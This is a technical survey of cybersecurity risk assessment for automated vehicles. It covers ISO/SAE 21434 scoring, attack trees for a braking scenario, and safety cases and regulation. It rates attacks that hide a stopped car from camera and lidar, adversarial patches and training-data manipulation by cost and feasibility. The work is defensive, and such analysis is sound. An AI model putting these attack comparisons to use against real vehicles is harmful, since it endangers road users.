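| Impact | High feasibility | Medium feasibility | Low feasibility | Very low feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Major | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Moderate | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

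In the braking example, a vehicle that hits a stationary car at up to 72 km/h can kill its passengers, so the impact is severe. The risk values are:

| How the analyst combines the steps | {H1, H2} | {N, P} |
|---|---|---|
| Add the points of the separate steps | Very low: 3 | Very low: 3 |
| Take the rating of the hardest step | Medium: 5 | Low: 4 |
| Rate the whole attack once | Low: 4 | Very low: 3 |

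Changing the rule raises the risk value of {H1, H2} from 3 to 5, across half the scale, without any new information about the attack. Two vehicles' risk values are comparable only if their manufacturers used the same rule to combine the steps and the same matrix.

Lautenbach and colleagues consider risks of 1 or 2 acceptable in most cases. But the lowest risk value for a severe impact is 3, so a manufacturer can't bring a potentially fatal attack down to 2 just by making it harder to carry out. The manufacturer would also have to reduce the harm, for instance by limiting the vehicle's speed, or else explain why a risk of 3 is acceptable.

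The matrix can also hide an improvement. Suppose a better lidar forces the attacker to use bespoke equipment, which scores 7 points instead of 4. The total for {H1, H2} rises from 20 to 23, but feasibility stays "low" and the risk value stays at 4. A manufacturer comparing defences should look at the points as well as the risk value.

### How averaging can hide a fatal accident

The standard rates impact on road users in four categories: safety, finance, operation and privacy. Lautenbach and colleagues give each category 0, 1, 10 or 100 points and calculate a weighted average, which they scale to between 0 and 1. An impact is severe if it scores 0.45 or more, and major if it scores at least 0.05 but less than 0.45.

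In their speed-limiter example, an attacker slows a truck down although it has not reached its limit. They add a category for the fleet owner's losses and give it and safety a weight of 10 each, while the other three categories have a weight of 1. Safety scores 1, the vehicle's operation 100 and the owner's losses 10, and the rest score 0. The result is:

(10 × 1 + 1 × 100 + 10 × 10) / (100 × 23) = 210 / 2,300 ≈ 0.091

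This is a major impact, which seems reasonable. But with the same weights, an attack that causes the worst possible safety impact and no other harm would score 1,000 / 2,300 ≈ 0.43, just short of severe. With four equally weighted categories, it would score only 0.25. In the braking example, this would lower the risk of {H1, H2} from 4 to 3 because the attack doesn't also violate privacy.

A simple way to avoid this is to use the highest rating in any category. Röttgermann and colleagues say the standard allows analysts to focus on the most critical category.

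### Deciding what to do about a risk

The manufacturer can avoid a risk by removing its source, such as the feature that creates it. It can share the risk, for example through insurance, although this does not protect the passengers. It can also reduce the risk or accept it.

If the manufacturer decides to reduce the risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal, such as "the vehicle detects a stationary car even if an attacker deceives one sensor". If it accepts or shares the risk, it writes a cybersecurity claim that explains why the risk is acceptable and which assumptions must remain true. For {N, P}, one such assumption might be that the position data travels on a network with no wireless connection. If a later software update gives that network a wireless connection, the manufacturer has to reconsider its decision.

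### Rating attacks by distance

The standard's other two methods for rating feasibility take less work. The attack-vector method considers only how close the attacker has to be, and the more remote the attack, the higher its feasibility. The other uses part of CVSS, a scoring system for software weaknesses. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give the formula:

exploitability = 8.22 × distance × complexity × privileges × user interaction

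Each factor is a number below 1, and higher numbers mean an easier attack. If the attacker needs physical access, the distance factor is 0.2. Even if the other factors are as high as possible, the attack scores only 8.22 × 0.2 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91, about a quarter of what it would score over the internet.

Such methods suit computers that anyone can reach over a network, but they work less well for vehicles. Oberti and colleagues give the example of reprogramming an engine controller. The standard's attack-vector table rates this attack low because it requires physical access. In practice it is common, because the attacker is often the vehicle's owner or a workshop hired by the owner, with unlimited time and unrestricted access to the vehicle.

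The attack-potential method could give the opposite result for the same attack. Suppose the attack takes less than a week (0 points) and requires a proficient person (3), restricted knowledge (3), unlimited access (0) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 10, so feasibility is high. These scores are illustrative. Oberti and colleagues think all three methods can give misleading results for engine controllers.

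Their solution is to adjust the ratings using the popularity of Twitter posts about such modifications. When they counted only recent posts, the vehicle's diagnostic connector replaced physical access as the most feasible route. This may help track what owners do to their own vehicles, but people who plan to make someone else's vehicle crash are unlikely to discuss it publicly on Twitter.

A patch on the broken-down car raises a similar problem. The attacker needs no network access but has to be at the scene, so a rating based on distance could be very low. Yet the patch may cost only a few dollars, and the attacker can leave before the vehicle arrives.

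Röttgermann and colleagues also expect the three methods to disagree, but did not test this. They compared attack potential with the original HEAVENS scoring, which uses the same factors except time, for all 256 combinations of the four shared factors. Because HEAVENS does not score time, they set the attack potential points for time to half the sum of the points for the other four. They report that the two methods gave the same feasibility rating for 189 combinations and differed by one level for the rest.

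Their printed tables do not produce this result. With the assumed points for time, 150 of the 256 combinations score at least 25, which means a rating of "very low". HEAVENS gives that rating to at most 35 combinations, so the two methods must disagree on at least 115. A company that uses HEAVENS should rescore some of its own attack paths before it treats the methods as equivalent.

### A study of 199 threats

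*STRIDE threat model-based framework for assessing the vulnerabilities of modern vehicles* (Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel, 2023) applies the standard's steps to four driver-assistance functions: navigation, lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and anti-lock braking. The researchers drew a diagram of the data flows, and a Microsoft program generated 212 possible threats from it. They removed 13 that did not apply, such as attacks that treated the driver as software, leaving 199.

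They followed the process through to the end only for lane keeping, where they rated the impact of ten threats. Their attack tree has two goals, altering the camera's images and stealing them. They then rated six threats for feasibility with an older version of CVSS, converted each rating to a number from 1 to 5 and multiplied impact by feasibility:

| Product | Risk level | Number of threats |
|---|---|---|
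| Below 4 | Low | 1 |
| 4–8 | Medium | 1 |
| 9–16 | High | 2 |
| Above 16 | Extreme | 2 |

They accepted the low risk and wrote five security requirements to reduce the others. Four of these protect the internal network, for example by encrypting its messages. The fifth, that lane keeping should not rely on cameras alone, is the only one likely to help against the simplest attack they describe, in which someone covers the camera with tape or shines a bright light at it.

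The one accepted risk depends on an arithmetic mistake. In this threat, parts connected to the network's gateway receive more information than they should. Abuabed and colleagues gave it 10 points for financial impact, which has a weight of 10, so its impact score should be 100, but the paper prints 0. The correct score raises its impact value from 1 to 4 and the product from 2 to 8, which makes the risk medium. They would presumably have reduced it as well.

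One of the extreme risk ratings is also doubtful. In this attack, someone connects a device to the car's internal network and reads all the messages. The study scores this as a remote attack, which gives 20 × 1 × 0.71 × 0.704 ≈ 10.0 out of 10. For another attack that also requires connecting a device, the study uses the local access factor, 0.395, instead of 1. Using 0.395 here would lower the score to about 3.9 and the risk from extreme to medium. The word "network" may have caused the confusion, since in CVSS it refers to remote attacks, not attacks through a cable inside a car.

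Abuabed and colleagues describe their ratings as approximate, and mainly wanted to test whether the process is practical. Two people from the car trade, a vocational school teacher and a workshop engineer, tried it. Both found most steps easy or moderately difficult, but they rated finding the attack paths, which is the step analysts draw the tree for, as hard, slow and laborious.

### An expert designs the patch, but anyone can apply it

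Some attack-potential factors suit adversarial examples well. For example, obtaining the model for a white-box attack scores 11 points for knowledge if only a few employees can access it, and 0 if anyone can download it.

Expertise and time are more difficult, because the person who designs a patch doesn't have to be the one who uses it. EVITA's method counts the effort of finding an attack together with the effort of carrying it out, although Ruddle and colleagues note that repeating an attack takes less effort. For {H1, H2}, the difference is large:

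| | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, who designs everything | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | Low | 4 |
| Later attacker, who downloads the designs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | High | 5 |

A manufacturer could rate both attackers and use the second rating as soon as someone publishes a working design. In the tree, an OR node under H1 could have "design a patch" and "download a patch" as alternatives. The higher rating then applies only if the downloaded patch also works on this vehicle's model.

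A second problem is that attack potential measures effort, not reliability. Ruddle and colleagues assume an attack will definitely succeed if the attacker's effort exceeds what the system can withstand. This is reasonable for breaking a lock, but a patch may fool a camera from one angle and fail from another. The leaf should state how reliable the patch has to be, such as "hide the car in nine out of ten approaches", and the analyst should rate the effort needed to achieve that.

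### How hard is it to reproduce a published attack?

Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, measured part of this effort in 2023. They tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing patches that make a model misread traffic signs. They used the white-box version, with the same type of model and the same data as the original researchers, and tested it on digital images:

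| Test | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Result with the original code | 77.53% |
| Their own version, same kinds of image changes | 75.37% |
| Their own version, no image changes | 68.44% |
| Their own version, different image changes | 54.97% |

The image changes imitate road conditions, such as a different viewing angle or light. The attack's success rate fell by about 20 percentage points when these changes differed from the ones used to design the patch. In a separate test, brighter images reduced the success rate from 70% to 35%, a change of perspective reduced it to 23%, and combinations of several changes reduced it to between 7% and 18%.

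The researchers also printed patches on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Small changes in the camera's angle could make the attack succeed or fail. Changes in lighting had less effect than in the digital tests, so an analyst can't rely on simulations to identify which real conditions matter most.

Reproducing the attack took a lot of programming, partly because the published description left out details and the code had faults. Hamon and Junklewitz know both AI and security, but in limited time they found no reliable way to produce patches that worked in the laboratory. They conclude that such attacks would be difficult on real roads without considerable resources and knowledge, and that this should lower the threat rating.

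This supports higher scores for time and expertise in an attack tree than the description "print a patch" suggests. But they studied only one attack method and one sign classifier, and the programming probably takes less effort today than it did in 2023. They also note that an attacker might get a similar effect by altering a sign at random. That would be another leaf under the same OR node, and the easier leaf would determine the node's rating.

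### Which attacks would someone choose?

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood that someone would use a particular type of attack in real life. It reviews 56 papers on physical attacks against perception, identifies eight types of attack, and rates each on how easy it is to set up, how well it avoids notice and how much it costs.

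The most favourable rating for the attacker counts as 1, the middle one as 2/3 and the least favourable as 1/3. They multiply the three numbers:

| Type of attack | Ease of setting up | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a car or person | High | High | Low | 1 |
| Patch on an object | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
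| Specially shaped object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Projected light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Sound | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

Lasers score low because the set-up costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to people on the street. Methods that rate attacks only by their success rate would overlook these drawbacks. The top-ranked attack would rank much lower if attacks were rated by distance, because the attacker has to place a printed image near the vehicle's route.

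Chakraborty and Chen describe the values as subjective and plan to replace them with results from a user study. They identified seven factors but used only three. The four they left out include the attack's success rate and how well it works in different conditions, so a cheap, inconspicuous poster that never fools a vehicle would still score 1. The scores can rank attacks but are not probabilities.

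Broad categories can also hide cheap versions of an attack. The near-infrared attack on sign recognition described earlier used equipment that cost less than $50. If its cost were rated "low" and the other two ratings stayed the same, its score would rise from 0.04 to 0.11, above the score for electromagnetic interference.

The ranking also does not account for the attacker's goal. Printed images rank first, but they mostly create false objects, so patches and specially shaped objects matter more for the braking tree. An analyst can use the three ratings to help score individual leaves, but should take the list of relevant attacks from the tree.

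Complete assessments of attacks on perception still seem uncommon. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites one study that applied a TARA to a self-driving vehicle's perception, including altered traffic signs, and another that rated the exposure and severity of attacks on various driving tasks but did not carry out a complete TARA.

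## How do the scores support a claim that the vehicle is safe?

Before a self-driving vehicle goes on the road, its manufacturer has to argue that it is acceptably safe. The risk values from a TARA cover only deliberate attacks. A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) covers accidental failures, and is defined in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The same event can get quite different ratings in the two analyses.

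### One missing car, two ratings

In a HARA, analysts rate a dangerous event on three scales. Severity, from S0 to S3, is how badly people would be hurt. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for someone to prevent the accident. Together, the three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and test the system.

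Suppose perception leaves the broken-down car off its list of objects. A software fault could cause this, and so could an attacker who hides the car from both sensors. With illustrative ratings for the fault and the earlier ones for the attack, the results are:

| | Software fault (HARA) | Attack {H1, H2} (TARA) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fatal injuries: S3 | Severe |
| Likelihood | The vehicle approaches a stationary car in under 1% of its driving time: E2 | 20 points of effort: low feasibility |
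| Can someone step in? | Nobody is watching the road: C3 | No separate rating |
| Result | ASIL B | Risk value 4 out of 5 |

The low exposure keeps the fault at ASIL B. This makes sense for brief, random faults. If the vehicle spends 0.5% of its driving time approaching stationary cars, only about one such fault in 200 will happen during an approach. But an attacker can make every attempt coincide with an approach, either by waiting for one or by parking a car in the lane. At the highest exposure, E4, the same event would be ASIL D. In a TARA, analysts therefore rate the effort an attack requires instead of exposure, and the difficulty of being in the right place at the right time counts towards the window of opportunity.

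### A joint analysis for neural networks

Attempts to combine the two analyses go back at least to SAHARA, a method from 2015. A recent one is *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, in which Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner run a HARA and a TARA side by side for camera perception. Both start from one description of the system. The HARA ends in safety goals and the TARA in decisions about how to treat each risk. They apply this workflow to five limitations of neural networks:

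- generalisation: the network performs poorly on unfamiliar scenes
- efficiency: it needs so much computing power that its output may be late
- explainability: nobody can easily trace why it made a decision
- plausibility: it can be confident about impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air
- robustness: small changes to the input can mislead it

For lack of robustness, the HARA gives the worst controllability rating, C3, because a highly automated vehicle has no driver to fall back on. The TARA lists three threats and rates the risk of each as high:

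| Threat | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| A specially made object in the scene | Medium: needs physical access |
| Manipulated images in the training data | High: easy to insert |
| A sticker that makes the network see a vehicle as empty road | Medium: attacker has to be close |

The sticker is almost the same as leaf H1. In the braking tree it is not enough on its own, because the lidar must also fail to detect the car.

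The HARA entry for robustness describes "crafted adversarial inputs", which are attacks, but gives them an exposure rating as if they were accidents. The entry would be cleaner if it rated an accidental disturbance, such as dirt on the lens, and left the crafted inputs to the TARA.

The two tables are also inconsistent about late output. In the HARA, a delay makes the vehicle fail to brake or steer in time, and no driver can override it. In the TARA, late output has only a medium impact. Its feasibility is low because the delay is an "internal issue", and the recommended treatment is to accept the risk and monitor it. Yet in the simulated car-following attack by Chen and colleagues, delayed perception caused a collision in all 40 runs. A joint analysis makes such mismatches easy to spot.

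Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, made without incident data or an expert panel. They carried out no attacks, considered no sensor except the camera, and did not calculate how errors spread to the rest of the vehicle.

The paper's table wrongly dates ISO/PAS 8800, a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to 2022. Its reference list gives the full designation as ISO/PAS 8800:2024. The other main dates match the timeline in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025): 2018 for the current edition of ISO 26262, 2021 for ISO/SAE 21434 and 2022 for ISO 21448.

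### Accidents and attacks in one tree

Separate safety and security analyses can miss events that need both an accident and an attack. Kumar and Stoelinga developed attack-fault trees to capture these events. Each leaf of the tree is either an attack step or a component failure (*Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*, 2019). *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that could crash into a person because a rotor breaks, or because an attacker floods its communication link and it loses control of its path.

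In the braking example, the branch for an undetected car could become:

- The car goes undetected (AND)
  - The camera misses it (OR)
    - H1: the attacker hides the car from the camera
    - G: glare blinds the camera
  - The lidar misses it (OR)
    - H2: the attacker hides the car from the lidar
    - F: the lidar has failed

Of the four minimal combinations, an attack tree would contain {H1, H2} and a fault tree would contain {G, F}, but neither would contain {H1, F} or {G, H2}. In {H1, F}, the lidar has failed, so the attacker only has to fool the camera.

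Suppose glare and lidar failure each affect 1% of approaches, independently. Without an attacker, both occur in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of approaches. An attacker who hides the car only from the camera, at a random time, needs the lidar to have failed, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. But if the attacker can tell that the lidar has failed, perhaps because it is visibly damaged, the chance rises to 0.5. The attack then costs $2,000 instead of the $12,000 needed to deceive both sensors.

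This makes it more valuable for a vehicle to notice a failed lidar and pull over. Doing so prevents {G, F}, which is rare, but also stops an attacker from exploiting the failure. A safety engineer who considered only accidents might give this defence a low priority.

The probabilities in a joint tree don't all apply to the same approaches. The 0.01 for a failed lidar applies to every approach, while the 0.5 for H1 applies only when someone attacks. The analyst should therefore report one result for approaches with an attacker and another for those without. Combining the two results would require knowing how often people attack.

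Other formalisms combine fault trees and attack trees differently. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) counts at least seven in common use. Its approach starts with a fault tree and replaces a component failure with an attack tree whose root is the goal of causing that failure. This would suit the case of an attacker who breaks the lidar on purpose. Attack-fault trees also have a voting node, which is satisfied when a set number of its inputs are. It could represent the rule that two of three sensors must detect an object, which otherwise takes three AND nodes.

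### From a tree to an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf et al., 2019) describes one common form with three elements. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is something like a test result or a design document, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague to test, so the manufacturer first makes it precise and then divides it into parts small enough for evidence to support or refute.

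Bloomfield and colleagues say that "systems are not safe if they are not secure", so a safety argument should cover attacks as well as accidents. An attack tree offers a natural way to divide the safety claim, because each minimal attack is a case the manufacturer has to address.

Such an argument needs to connect test results for a single component to the safety of the whole vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that one published safety case template makes one claim about crashes per million miles and another about the share of images in which a detector recognises traffic lights, but gives no argument connecting them. They make the connection with hazardous misperception patterns, which are sequences of errors that would cause a crash in a particular driving situation. In the braking example, the pattern occurs when perception misses the car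 until it is less than 25 metres away, but not when perception misses it only in a few distant frames.

The template then bounds the probability of a crash, partly from how often the driving situation and the error pattern occur. These frequencies raise the same problem as exposure in a HARA, since an attacker can deliberately cause a rare combination. For attacks, the claim should be about what happens once someone attempts one.

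The evidence also has to match the attack. Researchers sometimes prove that no change below a certain size can alter a network's answer for a particular image. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this weak support for a safety claim because the permitted size is arbitrary, nobody can list all the images that a vehicle will encounter, and an attacker can simply cover a stop sign. They also found ordinary programming errors in the YOLO detector, some of which could load wrong values into the network, so a safety claim needs evidence about the surrounding code as well as the trained network.

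### The argument for the braking example

A fragment of a safety case for the braking example might look like this. The defences and the values after them are fictitious.

The claim is that, at speeds up to 72 km/h, the vehicle brakes in time for a stationary car even if someone tries to prevent it, apart from the residual risk stated below.

The argument covers the attack tree's four minimal attacks. For each, the vehicle has a defence that makes at least one step much less likely to succeed, and a test supports the new likelihood.

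| Minimal attack | Defence | Test | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {H1, H2} | Lidar software looks for the "shadow" that a hidden object leaves in the data | Whole approaches on a track, with both sensors under attack | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| {L} | The vehicle slows down if perception sends nothing for half a second | Delays at different points of the approach | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| {N, P} | A gateway rejects messages without a valid key | Specialists try to get in and shift the position | 0.04 | 0.008 |
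| {N, B} | The same gateway | Specialists try to get in and suppress the brake command | 0.025 | 0.005 |

**Assumptions:** The tree includes every important attack, the steps succeed independently, and no wireless connection bypasses the gateway.

An attacker who tries everything has a 0.039 chance of success per attempt, down from 0.209. The possible harm is still severe. The manufacturer accepts this residual risk for now and will reconsider if an assumption fails or someone publishes a working attack on this lidar.

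The total counts the gateway only once: 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.991 ≈ 0.039. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often people attempt an attack. Out of a hundred independent attempts, about four would succeed on average, and each success could kill someone. A regulator could reasonably reject this safety case even though the defences have removed more than four fifths of the original chance of success.

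The manufacturer would also need 149 independent approaches without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that {H1, H2} succeeds less than 2% of the time. That result would cover only the attacks the testers tried. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, note that an attacker who knows about the shadow check may try to cover the shadow with false laser returns. The testers should therefore know how the defence works and try to defeat it.

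Such evidence is scarce in published research. Curran and colleagues found that defences against sensor attacks are often an afterthought to the attack and hard to prove secure.

The fragment's claim is about stationary cars, so it does not cover the specially shaped object that evades both sensors. The safety case should either include a separate claim about that object or list it as an open problem.

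### Residual risk across several functions

A defence such as the gateway protects more than the brakes, but an attack tree for a single function cannot show this. *Integrated Attack Tree in Residual Risk Management Framework* (Khan, Bryans and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for joining the trees of several functions. Its example combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with adaptive headlights. An attacker can enter through the mobile network, Bluetooth or the diagnostic port, all of which lead to the same gateway. From there, false messages could make the car brake suddenly, or turn off its headlights so that it hits a roadside tree.

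The method has ten steps. The analyst turns a diagram of the system into a graph of its information flows, identifies threats and rates their impact. Software then builds the joint tree by merging the parts that the functions share and attaching known attack trees from a library. Next, the analyst rates the feasibility of each path, calculates the initial risk, chooses defences and works out how much risk they remove. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is too high, the analyst goes back to identifying threats.

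The calculation treats risk as a flow that divides among the defences. Each defence removes a share between 0 and 1:

residual risk = initial risk − (flow to defence 1 × its share + flow to defence 2 × its share)

Khan, Bryans and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose the initial risk is 10, of which 6 is assigned to a defence that removes half of its share and 4 to one that removes a quarter. Together the defences remove 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 4, which leaves a residual risk of 6.

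This formula suits defences that deal with different threats. If an attacker has to get past both defences in turn, the second reduces only the risk that remains after the first, and the residual risk is 10 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 3.75. The initial risk is also a sum of risk ratings, so an analyst who describes one threat as two may double its contribution without any change to the vehicle. The paper scores impact from 1 for severe to 4 for negligible, so an analyst would have to reverse the scale before using it in a formula where higher numbers mean more risk.

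The hardest part is finding out how effective each defence is, which Khan, Bryans and colleagues leave to future work. Of the nine requirements they list for a risk management framework, their method fully meets five, partly meets two and does not yet meet two, one of which is to evaluate the defences. They report that it meets more than 75% of the requirements, which is true only if the partly met ones count. The joint tree is useful for finding shared weak points, but the method can't yet supply the "after" column in the braking example.

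### What the standards ask for

When a vehicle fails to detect another car, the standard that applies depends on the cause. A lidar breakdown falls under ISO 26262. Low sun that blinds a working camera falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, including those caused by the limits of sensors and machine learning. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards, so a lamp aimed at the camera to blind it falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The sun and the lamp may exploit the same weakness in the camera, so the safety and cybersecurity teams should share their findings.

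According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses their lack of robustness and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem and requires a rigorous justification of safety claims. Of these four standards, UL 4600 therefore comes closest to requiring an argument like the one above.

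### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries can use as a model for their own laws.

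The draft UN Regulation and the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both make a safety case central. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that any residual risk must be below the threshold of "unreasonable risk".

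Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

It is less clear whether the safety case has to cover attacks. Inside Global Tech lists cybersecurity among the technical requirements but does not mention a duty to address particular attacks in the safety case. The general threshold may imply one, because if a cheap poster could make a vehicle crash, the vehicle would hardly be free of unreasonable risk.

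Regulation 155, the UN's separate cybersecurity rule, may not fill the gap. Its text on EUR-Lex defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". An attacker who tampers with the brake command clearly poses such a threat. A patch on a broken-down car is harder to classify, because it doesn't alter any component of the approaching vehicle. Guidance on the new rules could settle the question, and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

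EU rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to provide documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In July, its road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to update its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the deadline for comments.

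## How complete and reliable are the trees, and can software build them?

The safety case for the braking example assumed that the attack tree includes every important attack. Suppose it omits one route with a 0.05 chance of success. An attacker who tries every attack then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.961 × 0.95 ≈ 0.087 instead of 0.039, and no calculation on the tree would reveal the difference.

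### Attacks that nobody thought of

A tree contains only attacks that someone has thought of, and experts overlook some even in systems they have just studied. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), seven automotive security experts drew trees for six systems. Two were door-control computers from different cars. The route from the infotainment system to the door computer was the same in both cars, but one had an exposed debugging connector along the way. Some experts treated the two cars too similarly and missed the connector. Some also drew attacks on components that did not exist.

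An analyst can't prove that a tree is complete, but later discoveries can show that it isn't. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) describes what to do when someone finds a new weakness in a vehicle. If the weakness lies on a known attack path, the analyst updates that path's ratings; otherwise, the analysts overlooked a threat. The braking tree, for example, turned out to need a separate leaf for a single object that evades both camera and lidar. A manufacturer could count how many new weaknesses fall outside its trees. If three of the last twenty did, it could hardly claim that the trees were complete.

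### Do two analysts draw the same tree?

*An ontological lens on attack trees* suggests that two people who separately draw a tree for the same situation will produce completely different ones, but it does not test this hypothesis. Yang and colleagues could have tested it, because their seven experts all drew trees for the same six systems, but they published scores for the quality of the trees and not for how much the experts agreed.

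Trees with different shapes can have the same meaning, so a fair test would compare their minimal attacks. Suppose one analyst finds {H1, H2}, {L}, {N, P} and {N, B}, and another finds {H1, H2}, {N, B} and {O}, the object that evades both sensors. Together they found five distinct attacks, and both found two of them, so their agreement is 2 / 5 = 40%.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and counting how many reappear in a second catch. Their formula gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 attacks here, which suggests that one is still missing. The true number is probably higher, because analysts who read the same papers tend to miss the same attacks.

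Ratings can differ even when the trees are the same. In the braking example, changing the rule for combining steps moved a risk value from 3 to 5. Grimm and colleagues, who draw on work with at least seven automotive companies, report that most companies use their own version of a TARA and that keeping results consistent is a problem within and between companies. Two analysts can at least use the same written rule, rate each attack separately and then discuss any ratings that differ.

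### What does a node stand for?

Before comparing two trees, an analyst has to check that their labels mean the same thing. *An ontological lens on attack trees* argues that the language of attack trees does not settle this. It examines a published tree about an industrial control system, in which some nodes are objects ("Database"), some are states ("Unavailable Network") and some are outcomes ("Incorrect estimates to customers"). A reader has to guess what the attacker would do to the database.

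AND nodes have a similar problem. In a tree for stealing a PIN, one AND node combines "intercept transactions" with "use (weak) plain RSA", a form of encryption. Intercepting transactions is an attacker's action, but weak encryption is more naturally a property of the system under attack, so it makes little sense to ask what it costs the attacker or how long it takes.

The paper identifies three further shortcomings:

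- The language has no explicit place for vulnerabilities, for the assets at stake or for the people who would suffer the harm.
- It gives analysts almost no guidance on how to split a goal.
- Trees are hard to connect with other data or with other methods of risk analysis.

A team that works together can settle many of these questions by talking. Vehicle manufacturers have a harder task because they must combine trees from different suppliers. Suppose the camera supplier gives "camera blinded" a value of 0.3, meaning that 30% of attempts make the image unusable. The lidar supplier gives "lidar blinded" the same value, but uses it to mean the chance that someone will try to blind the lidar during the vehicle's lifetime. Multiplying the two under an AND node gives 0.09, which has no useful meaning. Even if both values referred to attempts, the camera's might apply to a single image and the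 lidar's to a whole approach.

Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging TARA results. Suppliers are also reluctant to share details that might help an attacker. The team recommends that the contract between manufacturer and supplier specify what the two companies will share and which method they will use. For attack trees, the contract could also require each leaf to have a starting state, an end state and a definition of its number.

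*An ontological lens on attack trees* proposes a more thorough remedy, in which analysts would describe the risk in a database that distinguishes events, objects, vulnerabilities and intentions, and software would extract an attack tree from it. Analysts could then trace every node to an entry of a known type. The paper does not test whether analysts who work this way agree more often, and filling the database would take extra work. Careful labels may be enough for a single team with a small tree.

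### Ratings that go out of date

New tools can raise a risk value even if the vehicle stays the same. In the braking example, {H1, H2} scored 20 points, which gave a risk value of 4. If new tools cut the preparation time from nearly five months to three weeks and changed nothing else, the time score on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale given earlier would fall from 4 (up to six months) to 1 (up to one month). The total would fall to 17, which would raise feasibility to medium and the risk value to 5.

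UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, but Grimm and colleagues found that ISO/SAE 21434 gives little guidance on how to do this. The standard applies the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) while a manufacturer is developing a vehicle's concept, and mentions only in a side note that analysts can update threat scenarios later.

The paper proposes a process that runs for the vehicle's whole life. A change to hardware or software, a newly found weakness or an attack on a real vehicle would each trigger a review. The process would also record how the analysis of each component relates to that of the whole vehicle, so an analyst could trace a fault in one line of code to the harm it might cause. The proposal draws on established practice in computer security, but the paper does not report a trial at a car company.

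Attack trees suit such updates. If entering the internal network becomes easier, the analyst changes N once and recalculates both attacks that use it. The analyst can use the recorded reasons for each rating to see which leaves a new tool affects.

### Feedback and moving traffic

A vehicle's response to an attack changes what its sensors record next and the distance it needs to stop, and a leaf with one fixed value cannot represent both effects. Suppose a roadside lamp hides the broken-down car from the camera along a 20-metre stretch of road. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle passes through the stretch in one second. If it slows to 10 metres per second because its sensors disagree, the lamp affects the camera for two seconds, but the vehicle then needs 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop instead of 25.

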